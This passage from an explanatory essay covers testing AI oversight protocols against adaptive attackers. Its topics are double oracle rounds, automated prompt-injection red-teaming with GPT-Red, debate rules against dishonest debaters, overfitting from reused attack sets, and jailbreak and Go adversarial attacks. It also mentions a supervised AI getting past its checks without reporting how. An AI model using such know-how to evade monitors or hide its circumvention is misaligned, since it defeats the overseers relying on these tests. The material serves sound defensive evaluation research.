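Game theory has an exact model of the process. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), wanted to plan a robot's route past hidden sensors that an opponent had placed. Listing every option for both sides could take too much memory, so they started with a few and added more as needed. They called this the double oracle method. An oracle here is any procedure that finds one side's best reply to what the other side is doing. Applied to an oversight protocol, it works like this:

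1. Start with a few defences and a few attacks.
2. Find the best mix of the defences so far, meaning the probabilities of using each one that make the lowest catch rate over the attacks so far as high as possible. Find the attacker's best mix of attacks in the same way.
3. Search all possible attacks for the one that does best against the designers' mix, and add it to the list.
4. Search all possible defences for the one that does best against the attacker's mix, and add it too.
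5. Repeat from step 2 until neither search finds anything new.

Suppose there are three defences and three attacks, with these catch rates:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| Defence 2 | 40% | 90% | 30% |
| Defence 3 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The designers start with defences 1 and 2 and know only about attacks 1 and 2. Either defence alone guarantees a catch rate of only 40%. If they toss a coin for each payment to decide which defence to use, they catch (90 + 40) / 2 = 65% of either attack.

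The attacker then finds attack 3, which defences 1 and 2 each catch only 30% of the time. No mix of the two can do better, so the guarantee falls to 30%. The designers respond with defence 3, which restores the guarantee to 60%. Using defence 1 or 2 some of the time would lower the catch rate on attack 3, so they use defence 3 every time.

Each round also bounds the catch rate that the best protocol can guarantee. In the first round, the coin toss has a catch rate of 30% against the attacker's best reply, so the designers can guarantee at least 30%. If the attacker used attacks 1 and 2 equally often, no defence would catch more than 65%, so no protocol can guarantee more.

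| Round | Guarantee against attacks found so far | Lower limit on the best guarantee | Upper limit on the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 30% | 65% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

After round 1, the designers would have reported a worst case of 65% when the true one was 30%. Their final score is lower than their first, but the protocol is now twice as good against an informed attacker. If they had kept testing with only attacks 1 and 2, they would have rejected defence 3 because it scored 60% instead of 65%.

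The method also keeps every old attack on the list. If the designers replied only to the latest attack, they would answer attack 2 with defence 2, and the attacker would go back to attack 1. They would then switch to defence 1, and the attacker would go back to attack 2. The catch rate would fall to 40% each time the attacker switched, however many rounds they ran.

### When the rounds settle

McMahan and colleagues prove that the method always reaches the best possible guarantee if both sides have a finite number of options and each search finds the best reply. Because the options are finite, the additions must stop, at the latest when the lists contain every option. If neither search finds anything new, both best replies were already on the lists, so the lower and upper limits must be equal.

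In practice the method can finish long before the lists are full. In one of their test problems the opponent had 328 possible sensor placements, and the method finished after 47 rounds. It adds at most one placement per round, so it needed no more than 48 of them. This is only partly encouraging for a red team that can't list every attack, because the search for the opponent's best reply in these experiments checked every placement in every round, which no red team can do with attacks on a payment assistant.

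If the red team had missed attack 3, neither search would have found anything new in the first round, and the designers would have stopped and reported 65%. If a round produces no successful new attack, it can therefore mean that the protocol is as good as it can be, or that the attackers missed one.

The options aren't finite in any useful sense either. Repeated rounds can still improve a protocol, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they will end or that the last score will be right. The rounds may go on for a long time without the defender catching up, as researchers found when they retrained Go programs against their attackers.

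### GPT-Red

OpenAI has automated the rounds on a very large scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, GPT-Red, to attack other models while those models trained to resist it. Their paper, *GPT-Red*, repeats the warning, made in the 2025 re-test of twelve language-model defences, that small collections of known attacks lead to overfitting. Milad Nasr, who led the re-test, is also on the GPT-Red team.

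GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defending model fail. A defender earned a reward when it resisted the attack and still completed its ordinary task, so it couldn't earn one by refusing the task. GPT-Red could change only something a real outsider might control, such as one search result or one file, and it earned nothing for attacks that broke this rule.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained mostly on prompt injection in simulated web browsing, email, coding and similar work. Its opponents included OpenAI's earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. The training used about as much computing as OpenAI's reinforcement learning for a new production model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

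In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attacks. When the team trained the attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker did well against that defender but worse against others, so it had overfitted too. Training against many different defenders made the attacks more varied, which fits the double oracle rule of keeping every strategy found so far.

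The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), claims that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attack arrives in the conversation itself and not in material that the model reads. OpenAI also says that the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer. Other tests gave less flattering figures:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
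| New attacks in scenarios from the Gray Swan contest | GPT-Red | Under 4% succeeded |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | GPT-Red | Under 23% succeeded, compared with over 90% on GPT-5 |
| Attacks, task collections and a whole type of work left out of GPT-5.6's training | GPT-Red | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| Replay of attacks from the Gray Swan contest | People | None succeeded, after the team corrected one grading error |

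The figures for the strongest attacks come from MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*. Grading errors and ambiguous cases make a perfect score impossible on some of these tests, so the model's true resistance may be somewhat better than 50% to 89%. But the 0.05% figure is still a poor predictor of how GPT-5.6 would do against attacks unlike those it trained on.

Only the replay involved attackers from outside the loop. (OpenAI also ran an older public collection of attacks from an online game, on which GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1.) The contestants wrote their attacks in 2025 against earlier models and could not study GPT-5.6. The contest had shown that attacks that beat a weak model can be useless against a strong one, so the perfect score is only weak evidence. A test by people who could attack GPT-5.6 directly after its training had finished would be much more informative.

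OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with human attackers. It reports that in a copy of the contest's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The human figure looks low, since contestants had succeeded in 35% of the main scenarios even against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest. The 13% may be an average over individual attacks, because Wallace and colleagues say they compared average success rates. They also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't.

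According to MIT Technology Review, GPT-Red is weaker at attacks that take several turns of conversation or use images, and people still find attacks that it misses. OpenAI sometimes gives it an attack that a person invented and asks it for every variation. This division of labour is sensible because the person supplies a new family of attacks and the program generates the variations, but the loop of attack and repair still depends on people outside it for some of its ideas.

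### How the rules of debate changed

OpenAI's loop retrains a model, but an oversight protocol also includes rules and people. In 2019, some OpenAI researchers put a whole protocol through repeated rounds of attack and repair. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments with debate, in which two experts argue in front of a judge who knows less than they do. One expert defends the right answer honestly, and the other defends a wrong one by any means. If the judge can reliably tell which expert is honest, people might use the same arrangement to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

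The team used short, tricky physics questions and wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They ran some debates and looked at the results. If the protocol seemed to work, they planned to try harder to break it, with more difficult questions, outside attackers or a bounty. If it failed, they worked out exactly why, designed a new rule and made it practical enough for people to use.

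At first it failed a great deal, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. The main changes were these:

| What dishonest debaters did | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoided questions and drew attention away from weak points | Each new round concentrates on one disputed claim |
| Took control of how the judge saw the question | Both debaters make their own case, and object to the other's, at the same time |
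| Used ambiguous terms and chose the meaning later | A debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate |

(With human debaters, a teammate can play the part of the copy.)

One repair, narrowing each round to a single claim, made ambiguity a more serious problem because a debater had only 250 characters to define an unfamiliar concept. If the team had kept testing with the old evasions, it would have seen only an improvement. Where the researchers were unsure about the rules, they favored the dishonest debater. When the debaters disputed several claims, for instance, the dishonest one chose which to pursue.

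Then they ran into a problem that further rules did not fix. A dishonest debater could make an argument so large that neither side could find the flaw, even if both knew it had one. The rules treated an argument as sound if the opponent couldn't point to an error, so the dishonest side won. Treating every such argument as unsound could also have penalized honest debaters, whose arguments can be just as long and hard to check.

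Researchers now call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A 2024 proposal avoids it by making debaters write out their whole argument in a form a person could check, which gives up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) instead have one debater, the prover, break the question into smaller claims, while the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can locate an error, the estimator wins, so a dishonest prover gains nothing from an argument that nobody can check.

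Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. A chain of 100 independent steps is 37% certain as a whole if each step is 99% certain, but 90% certain if each step is 99.9% certain. The protocol would reject an argument this sensitive even if it were correct. Designers may well accept this, since rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a wrong one, but the prover will be unable to find a stable argument for some true answers.

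An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the six authors found and fixed the error. The corrected theorem is about idealised debaters, so the new rules still need the same kind of trials with people that the old ones went through.

### Assessment after release

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* made continuing assessment part of the decision to release a system. The principles cover misuse safeguards, which are meant to stop users from getting harmful help from an AI model, but a company could apply the five steps to the payment assistant with little change:

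1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and under what assumptions. The company might require that nobody, including the assistant, can send money to an account that the supplier hasn't confirmed.
2. List the safeguards, including the ones that keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that they are good enough, for example from red teams, fixed sets of attacks and automated attacks. Third parties should either gather some of it or assess what the company gathered.
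4. Plan regular reassessment, because new attacks can weaken a safeguard that was adequate at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

Under the last step, a good test score isn't enough for release without a credible plan to keep testing. The institute's full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers. OpenAI was doing some ongoing work of this kind by the end of the year. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses automated attackers to find and patch weaknesses in a browser agent it had already released.

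Reassessment is harder when the attacker may be the supervised system itself. People who find a new jailbreak often post it online, where the developer can read it, but an AI system that gets past its checks does not report how it did so. The payment company would have to rely more on planned rounds of attack and on the random sample of payments that its staff review regardless of suspicion score. It should also run a new round whenever it changes the model, even if nothing has gone wrong.

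### New attacks soon become known ones

In each round, the designers study the new attacks and repair the protocol against them. After ten rounds of 120 attacks, they have done this for all 1,200. A catch rate then measured on those 1,200 would therefore have the same fault as the 95% in the original payment example, however varied the attacks are.

The company can avoid this by holding back some of the new attack ideas in each round, as it would with whole families of attack, and using them only for scoring. It runs the reserved attacks once, on both the old and the repaired versions, and publishes the result. These attacks then join the known set, and the designers can use them in the next round.

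Suppose the attackers come up with twelve ideas and write ten attacks for each. The designers see eight of the ideas, and the other four stay in reserve.

| Attacks | Catch rate, old version | Catch rate, repaired version | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 shown to the designers | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| 40 in reserve | 50% | 65% | 15 points |

The company should report 65%. The repairs helped somewhat in general, but 25 points of the 40-point rise did not carry over to the reserved ideas.

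In one test, Wallace and colleagues used a stricter division, training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and testing it on the stronger half. This makes a good result more convincing, but it also withholds the most dangerous attacks from the training meant to stop them.

Any reserve of attacks has this drawback to some degree, because the company knows about weaknesses that it isn't letting its designers repair. If the protocol already handles real payments and a reserved attack could do serious damage, the company should show the attack to the designers at once and have the attackers write a replacement.

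The reserve is also hard to replenish and gives imprecise estimates. Each attack in it can be used for a clean test only once, and new ones probably get harder to find as the obvious ideas run out. With 40 attacks, a measured catch rate of 65% could mean a true rate from about 50% to 78%. The real uncertainty is larger because the 40 attacks are based on only four ideas.

To compare one round with the next, the company also has to run old versions of the protocol on the new attacks. OpenAI did something similar when it tested each of its models from GPT-5.3 onwards against GPT-Red in the same scenarios.

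Repeated rounds also give the company more chances to get a lucky score. Suppose the protocol catches 80% of new attacks and none of the repairs makes any difference. In a single round with 40 reserved attacks, the protocol has about an 8% chance of scoring 90% or more. Over ten such rounds, the chance of at least one score that high is about 55%. A company that stops at the first good score will therefore often overstate how well its protocol works. It should set the number of rounds in advance or publish the score from every round.

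The red team also wrote the reserved attacks before the repairs, so the company should save some of the team's time for attacking the new version before anyone calculates the score.

In the example, 14 of the 40 reserved attacks still got through. Once the designers repair those weaknesses too, the protocol will probably stop more than 65% of attacks, but it won't have a clean score until the next round. The company can reasonably deploy it anyway, as long as it discloses that the 65% was measured on the previous version.

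## Does reusing the same tests distort the score?

Writing new attacks for every round is expensive, so a company has good reason to reuse old ones. Supporters of a fixed attack set think the score stays useful for a long time, while critics expect it to become misleading quickly. Machine-learning researchers have the same disagreement about their own tests, each of which may be used to evaluate thousands of programs. They have produced theory and evidence on how much harm reuse does.

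### The best of fifty versions

Suppose the designers of the payment protocol build fifty versions, run all of them on the same 200 attacks and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose also that every version really catches 90% of attacks of this kind, so there is no best version to find. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one score, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

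The highest of fifty independent draws from a bell curve averages about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the winning version should score about 94.8%. (The bell curve is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives 94.5%.) The designers would report that about one attack in twenty gets through, when the true rate is one in ten.

The scores for single families are even less reliable. If a family has forty attacks, the chance that at least one of the fifty versions catches all forty is slightly above 50%.

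These figures assume that luck affects each version separately. But the versions probably share most of their rules, so they catch and miss mostly the same attacks. An attack set that happens to be easy for one version is easy for all of them, so picking the winner inflates the score only a little. Any two of the fifty versions would get the same result on 82% of attacks if they missed attacks independently. If they get the same result on 98%, the winner should score only about 91.6%. All fifty scores may still be a couple of points too high or too low together, but choosing among them doesn't make that shared error worse.

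*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity in 66 programs that classify pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection. On average, two programs were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent.

The size of the test matters even more. Mania and colleagues calculate that researchers could run about 257,000 programs, chosen in advance, on ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one point of the truth. Allowing for similarity between the programs makes that number about four times larger. With 200 attacks and a true catch rate of 90%, the calculation without similarity allows only two or three versions of a protocol, even with a margin of five points.

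### Choosing each version after seeing the last score

Designers usually look at one version's score before deciding what to change in the next, rather than planning fifty versions in advance. Research in adaptive data analysis, the branch of statistics that studies this practice, shows that it can make the error grow much faster.

Suppose a protocol truly catches 80% of attacks and its designers try fifty small changes. Each change catches some new attacks but misses equally many that the protocol used to stop, so none helps in general. On the 200 test attacks, though, each change happens to gain or lose one attack, which is half a point. Picking the best single change therefore adds only half a point, but a designer who keeps every change that seemed to help will keep about 25. If their effects add up, the score rises by 12.5 points to 92.5%, while the true catch rate is still 80%.

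Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) produced this effect with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Their simulated analyst had 10,000 cases for training and another 10,000 held out for testing. Each case had 10,000 measurements and a randomly chosen label, so no program could truly predict more than 50% of the labels. The analyst kept measurements that seemed to match the labels in both sets, then combined 500 of them into one program. This program scored over 63% on the held-out cases because the analyst had used those cases both to choose the measurements and to test the result, which inflated the score without any cheating.

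For k versions and n test cases, the standard results for the largest error are:

- **Versions fixed in advance:** of the order of √(log k / n)
- **Each version chosen after seeing earlier scores:** potentially of the order of √(k / n)

Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they are more useful for showing how the error grows than for calculating it. Going from 50 versions to 5,000 multiplies the error by about 1.5 under the first formula and by 10 under the second. The second formula gives the error that a simple strategy for combining lucky results can produce, and most designers will cause less error than that.

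### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also proposed a way to keep using held-out cases safely. Their method, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from each test. For the payment protocol, it would work like this:

1. The company divides its attacks at random into a practice set, which the designers can study, and a reserve, which somebody else keeps.
2. The designers submit a version of the protocol, and a program calculates its catch rate on both sets.
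3. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, the program returns the practice score. The designers learn only that the reserve roughly agrees.
4. If the rates differ by more, the program returns the reserve score with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

(The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that the designers can't work out the reserve score from whether a version passes.)

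A version that does equally well on both sets uses none of the budget, so designers who make general repairs can test a great many versions. In the random-data experiment, Thresholdout reported an accuracy close to the true 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the measurements did carry information about the label, and the analyst still built a good program from the data.

The difficulty with attack scores is getting enough data. To have 95% confidence that the answers for fifty versions are within ten points of the truth, with a budget of one, the company would need a reserve of about 1.3 million attacks under the theorem. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants in their proof for direct use, and their experiments worked with 10,000 cases and less strict settings. But 200 attacks are still few. If the company splits them into two sets of 100, a version with a true catch rate of 90%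 on both will show a difference of more than four points about a third of the time by chance. A small company would do better to choose the protocol using one set and run the winner once on the other, accepting a standard error of three points.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simpler method for competitions, where the organisers need an accurate score only for the best entry so far. A tester who keeps a hidden attack set could apply it as follows:

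1. Choose a step size, such as two points.
2. Run each new version on the hidden attacks.
3. If its catch rate beats the best published score by more than one step, publish the new rate, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Designers who try fifty useless changes will then mostly see the same score, so they can't tell which changes were slightly lucky. The error in the best score is at most on the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), where k is the number of versions tested and n is the number of attacks. With 200 attacks, going from 50 versions to 5,000 raises this bound by only about 15%. But the bound for 50 versions is already about 36 percentage points before any constant factor, which is too large to be useful with so few attacks.

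Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own step size by comparing the new protocol's result on each attack with the previous best protocol's. Suppose the previous best catches 180 of the 200 attacks and the new protocol catches 184, a gain of two points. If the new protocol catches six attacks that the previous best missed and misses two that it caught, the required improvement is 1.4 points, so the gain counts. If it gains fourteen and loses ten, the required improvement is 2.5 points and the gain doesn't count, because with so many changed results, a net gain of four attacks could easily be luck.

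They tried this version on 1,785 real entries from a competition to predict photo quality. The ranking hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the trial shows that the Ladder does no harm to a sound leaderboard but doesn't show whether it can correct a distorted one. In a simulation where a participant deliberately exploited the scores, ordinary scores became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed small.

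*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in the method that leads to severe overfitting when the test is small, and most attack sets are small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test cases the method needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Several teams of designers comparing scores would cause the same problem.

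Both methods also prevent designers from seeing which payments got through. A designer who knows only that the score didn't improve can't repair the weakness, so the company would need a separate practice set for that. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes a compromise in which people choose how to weight the parts of a test, and the evaluator reports only an estimate of the best score so far under that weighting. The parts could be families of attacks, so designers could learn where the protocol was weak without reading the hidden attacks.

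### ImageNet and Kaggle

Most researchers have never used either method, yet the scores on their shared tests have held up surprisingly well. Some of the best evidence comes from the new picture tests that Recht and colleagues built after researchers had been tuning programs to the original tests for almost ten years.

| Collection | New pictures | Fall in accuracy on new pictures | Gain on new pictures for each point gained on old ones |
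|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 3 to 15 points | 1.7 points |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 11 to 14 points | 1.1 points |

The scores fell a lot, but the last column suggests that reuse didn't cause the drop. If later programs had done better only by fitting the old pictures, their advantage would have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, it grew slightly on ImageNet and considerably on CIFAR-10, and the ranking of the programs stayed almost the same.

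The choice of pictures mattered much more. Recht and colleagues had asked online workers to pick out the pictures that matched each label. They built three ImageNet tests from the same pool, differing in how many workers had selected each picture. Average accuracy was 12 points lower than on the original test in one of them and 2 points higher in another. Overfitting that lowered every program's score equally on the new tests could still have gone unnoticed, because it would not have changed the programs' ranking or shrunk the later ones' advantage.

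*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) avoided the problem of harder cases by using data from Kaggle, which hosts prediction competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test at random into a public and a private part. Entrants see their public score after every submission, but the private score stays hidden until the end and decides the winner. A public score well above the private one is therefore a sign of overfitting.

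The study covered 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 33 of the 34 scored on accuracy, the two scores stayed close across the submissions as a whole. Roelofs and colleagues then looked at the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. In the four busiest accuracy competitions, the differences were about one point at most, and in one of the four the private scores were higher. Gaps too large for chance were more common among the top submissions than among the teams' first submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred, but its effect was small.

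The exceptions are more worrying for anyone testing an oversight protocol. One competition had a public test of only 90 cases. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people, so the test contained far less independent information than its size suggested. A set of 200 attacks from five families is also small, and it contains far less independent information than 200 unrelated attacks would.

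Blum and Hardt suggest that ordinary practice does so little harm partly because researchers who check only whether a new program clearly beats the previous best are, in effect, following the Ladder. Another explanation concerns how much information about the test a program's design could contain. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do machine-learning research, cites a proposal to measure overfitting by how much information it takes to describe a program to an expert who has never seen the test results. By that standard, a rule to hold every payment to a recently changed bank account is fairly safe, since it takes one sentence to describe. A list of sixty account numbers copied from the attack set is riskier, because most of its description is information about the test.

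### When tuning to a leaderboard went wrong

Reusing the same tests can still distort the score when people pursue small gains. In a Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its public results showed a sharp peak that was missing from its private results.

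*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) examines one entry to a challenge on measuring muscles in ultrasound images. Only the large design decisions held up on the private data. Chance error in the public score was probably 0.005 to 0.008, so an improvement of 0.003 had only a 60% to 70% chance of being real. The entry also had a safeguard against overfitting, but it used the same public data and didn't help. Designers of oversight protocols who keep a repair because it caught one more attack out of 200 have similarly weak evidence for it.

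Tuning on the test material is more dangerous than tuning on scores. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes older language models that researchers deliberately trained on material from a public test. The models got strong leaderboard scores but lacked comparable general ability. Kaggle's entrants mostly had only a score to work from, while the designers in the payment example read the sixty attacks that got through and wrote repairs for them. The Kaggle results therefore probably understate the harm from an ordinary cycle of attack and repair.

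### Attackers do not choose cases at random

Even a perfect method for reusing tests would give the designers a limited result. Dwork and colleagues and Blum and Hardt both assume that test cases and future cases are drawn independently from the same population. Kaggle makes this nearly true by splitting a single dataset at random. Under that assumption, a good score on the hidden part is strong evidence about performance on the next case.

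An attacker who knows the protocol's weak spot targets it every time, however rare such attacks were in the test, and this breaks the assumption. The 1999 DARPA evaluation is a better guide to this problem than Kaggle because detectors in it did far worse on new attacks than on old ones.

Even without an attacker, a slight change in how Recht and colleagues selected pictures moved accuracy by 14 points. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that changes in the kind of data may be a more pressing problem than reuse, and they question whether limiting reuse makes machine learning more reliable. That doubt is reasonable for large, random test sets, but less so for attack sets, which are usually small and whose failures designers often read in full.

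Suppose the winner of the fifty versions scored 94.8% on families A to E, truly catches 90% of attacks from those families, and catches only 50% of attacks from family F. Its reported score is then 44.8 points above its true worst case:

| Part of the gap | Size | What can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the luckiest version | 4.8 points | New attacks from families A to E, or strict limits on what designers learn from the old ones |
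| Leaving out family F | 40 points | Attacks from family F |

Statistical methods can remove nearly all of the first part, and running the chosen version once on 200 new attacks from the known families would do this on average. These methods can't reduce the 40 points. A company with money for only one improvement to its tests should usually spend it on finding new families, unless it has been choosing among many versions on a very small attack set.

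## Do defences tuned on known attacks stop new ones?

Spending the money on new families of attack makes sense only if repairs for the old families do little to stop the new ones. Suppose the assistant redirects a payment to a false account. The designers could add that account to a blocklist, which would stop only that attack. Or they could have staff phone the supplier before the company first pays any account, which would stop most redirected payments and might also expose some invented suppliers. If most repairs worked like the phone call, a known attack set would be much more useful than its critics say.

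Researchers have measured how well defences tuned on known attacks work against new ones in language models, a Go program and image classifiers. Most of these experiments date from before 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the difference between the results for old and new attacks still matters.

### Learning from one example

The most favourable results come from jailbreaks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, gave a defence one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak and measured how well it then stopped others. Their best method worked like this:

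1. A language model summarised the approach in each example and tried to write 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests.
2. The researchers trained a filter, a small language model that reads each request before the main model does, on the imitations and on harmless requests.
3. They set the filter's threshold to refuse about as many harmless requests as before.
4. They tested it on new attacks of the same six kinds, and on variants it had not seen.

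Averaged over three models, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the same kinds of attack and by 93.6% on the variants. With those reductions, an attack that used to work half the time would work 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.2% of the time as a variant. The filter was less effective against variants, but it had clearly generalised beyond the six examples.

Much of the filter's success came from the imitations. When it trained only on repeated copies of the examples, attacks across both tests succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when it had the full set of imitations. A second method, in which a language model wrote text-matching patterns to block attacks, also did very well on the original kinds after one example. It lost much more of its advantage on the variants than the filter did, as expected of something closer to a blocklist.

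All the variants belonged to the same six strategies. Some used more of the same material or a different disguise, and others added a second trick to the first. The benchmark included no entirely new strategies, so the 93.6% is evidence only about variants of known ones. It is also an average over the six strategies, so it doesn't show the worst case.

The test attacks were fixed sets, so nobody revised them after seeing what the new filter blocked. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the technique might design attacks to get around it. They also say the approach suits cases where a single failure does little harm, since somebody has to notice the first successful attack before the defence can learn from it. The payment company could accept such a failure on a small invoice but probably not on a large one.

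### The Go program that kept losing

Results from Go are much less favourable. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker program purely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). KataGo plays far better than any human, but the attacker won 97% of their games by exploiting KataGo's poor judgement of ring-shaped groups of stones. The attacker was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. A Go expert on the team learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

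This weakness looks easy to repair, because people can explain it to a novice and the rules of Go limit what an attacker can do. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, first against old attackers and then against new ones trained against the defended program. The new attackers could query the program's neural network but not see inside it.

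KataGo's developer had already started on the first defence. From December 2022, he had the program start a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack, and he later added positions from newer attacks. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, with KataGo playing 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the usual design.

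| Program | Win rate of earlier attackers | Win rate of new attacker, 4,096 search steps per move | Same, 65,536 steps | Attacker's training, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, June 2022 | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| More practice positions, May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 59% | 42% | 26% |
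| Different network | 2.5% | – | 78% | 467% |

(The 2.5% is for the original attacker when the new program used only 512 search steps. The undefended program still lost 72% of its games with ten million steps.)

Every defence nearly eliminated losses to the earlier attackers but failed against a new one. The May 2024 version shows this most clearly. Its developer had added positions from an earlier attacker, and that attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older attacker to the repaired program and won 75% of games.

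The last column covers all of an attacker's training, including that of any earlier attacker it started from. Adaptation alone often took far less computing. For the May 2024 version, it took 293 days on one graphics processor, compared with about 41,500 to train KataGo. The 467% in the bottom row looks high because the new program had trained only briefly. Adapting the original attacker to it took about 410 processor-days, fewer than the 563 used to train the program.

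All but one of the new attackers used ring-shaped groups. People see only slight differences between these attacks, and an amateur could defend against every one. Yet after nine rounds, KataGo had still not learned the general lesson, which a novice can pick up from a short explanation. The remaining attacker used an unrelated idea. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 search steps, where KataGo is still superhuman, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

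The defences helped somewhat. A fresh attacker trained with 5% of the computing used to train the nine-round program won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. The attacker that won 65% against the December 2023 version built almost the same shape every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defender's training had narrowed the range of attacks that worked. The nine-round program also became weaker at ordinary play, losing 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo it had started from.

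Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. The attacker trained on the May 2024 version of KataGo also beat older versions. At the highest search level in the table, it won 35% of games against the December 2023 version, while the attacker trained against that version won 27%. The older version evidently already had this weakness, and earlier searches for attacks had missed it.

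Tseng and colleagues also cite ResTNet, a 2024 Go network that combines the two kinds of design. It resisted the ring-shaped attack better than a standard network of similar size but remained vulnerable. The test used existing positions and no newly trained attacker, so given KataGo's record, the improvement may not last.

### Training on one kind of alteration

The Go results are mostly about variants, so an older study of image classifiers is more useful for new families of attack. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on pictures that an attack had altered, then tested them on six kinds of alteration that the main defences had not trained on, such as warping the picture or adding artificial fog or snow. Each attack tailored its alteration to harm the particular classifier's performance.

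They scored each defence against each attack, using six strengths of attack:

score = 100 × (the defence's total accuracy) / (the total of the best accuracies reached by training on that same attack)

A score of 100 therefore means the defence does as well as it would if its designers had known about the attack. The last column below shows the average score for the six unlisted attacks.

| Alteration used in training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Score on that alteration | Average score on six unlisted kinds |
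|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | – | 14.0 |
| Limited change to each pixel, weak | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| Same, moderate | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Same, strong | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Same, strongest | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Limited total change to the picture | 76.8% | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| Both | 68.4% | 81.5 and 87.9 | 50.9 |

Training on a single kind of alteration helped classifiers resist unlisted attacks too. The best version, which limited the total change to the picture, raised the average score on those attacks from 14.0 to 50.7. Adding the second kind of alteration took twice as much computing and raised the average only to 50.9. Both results were far below what classifiers trained directly on an unlisted attack could achieve, since they could score above 80 on it.

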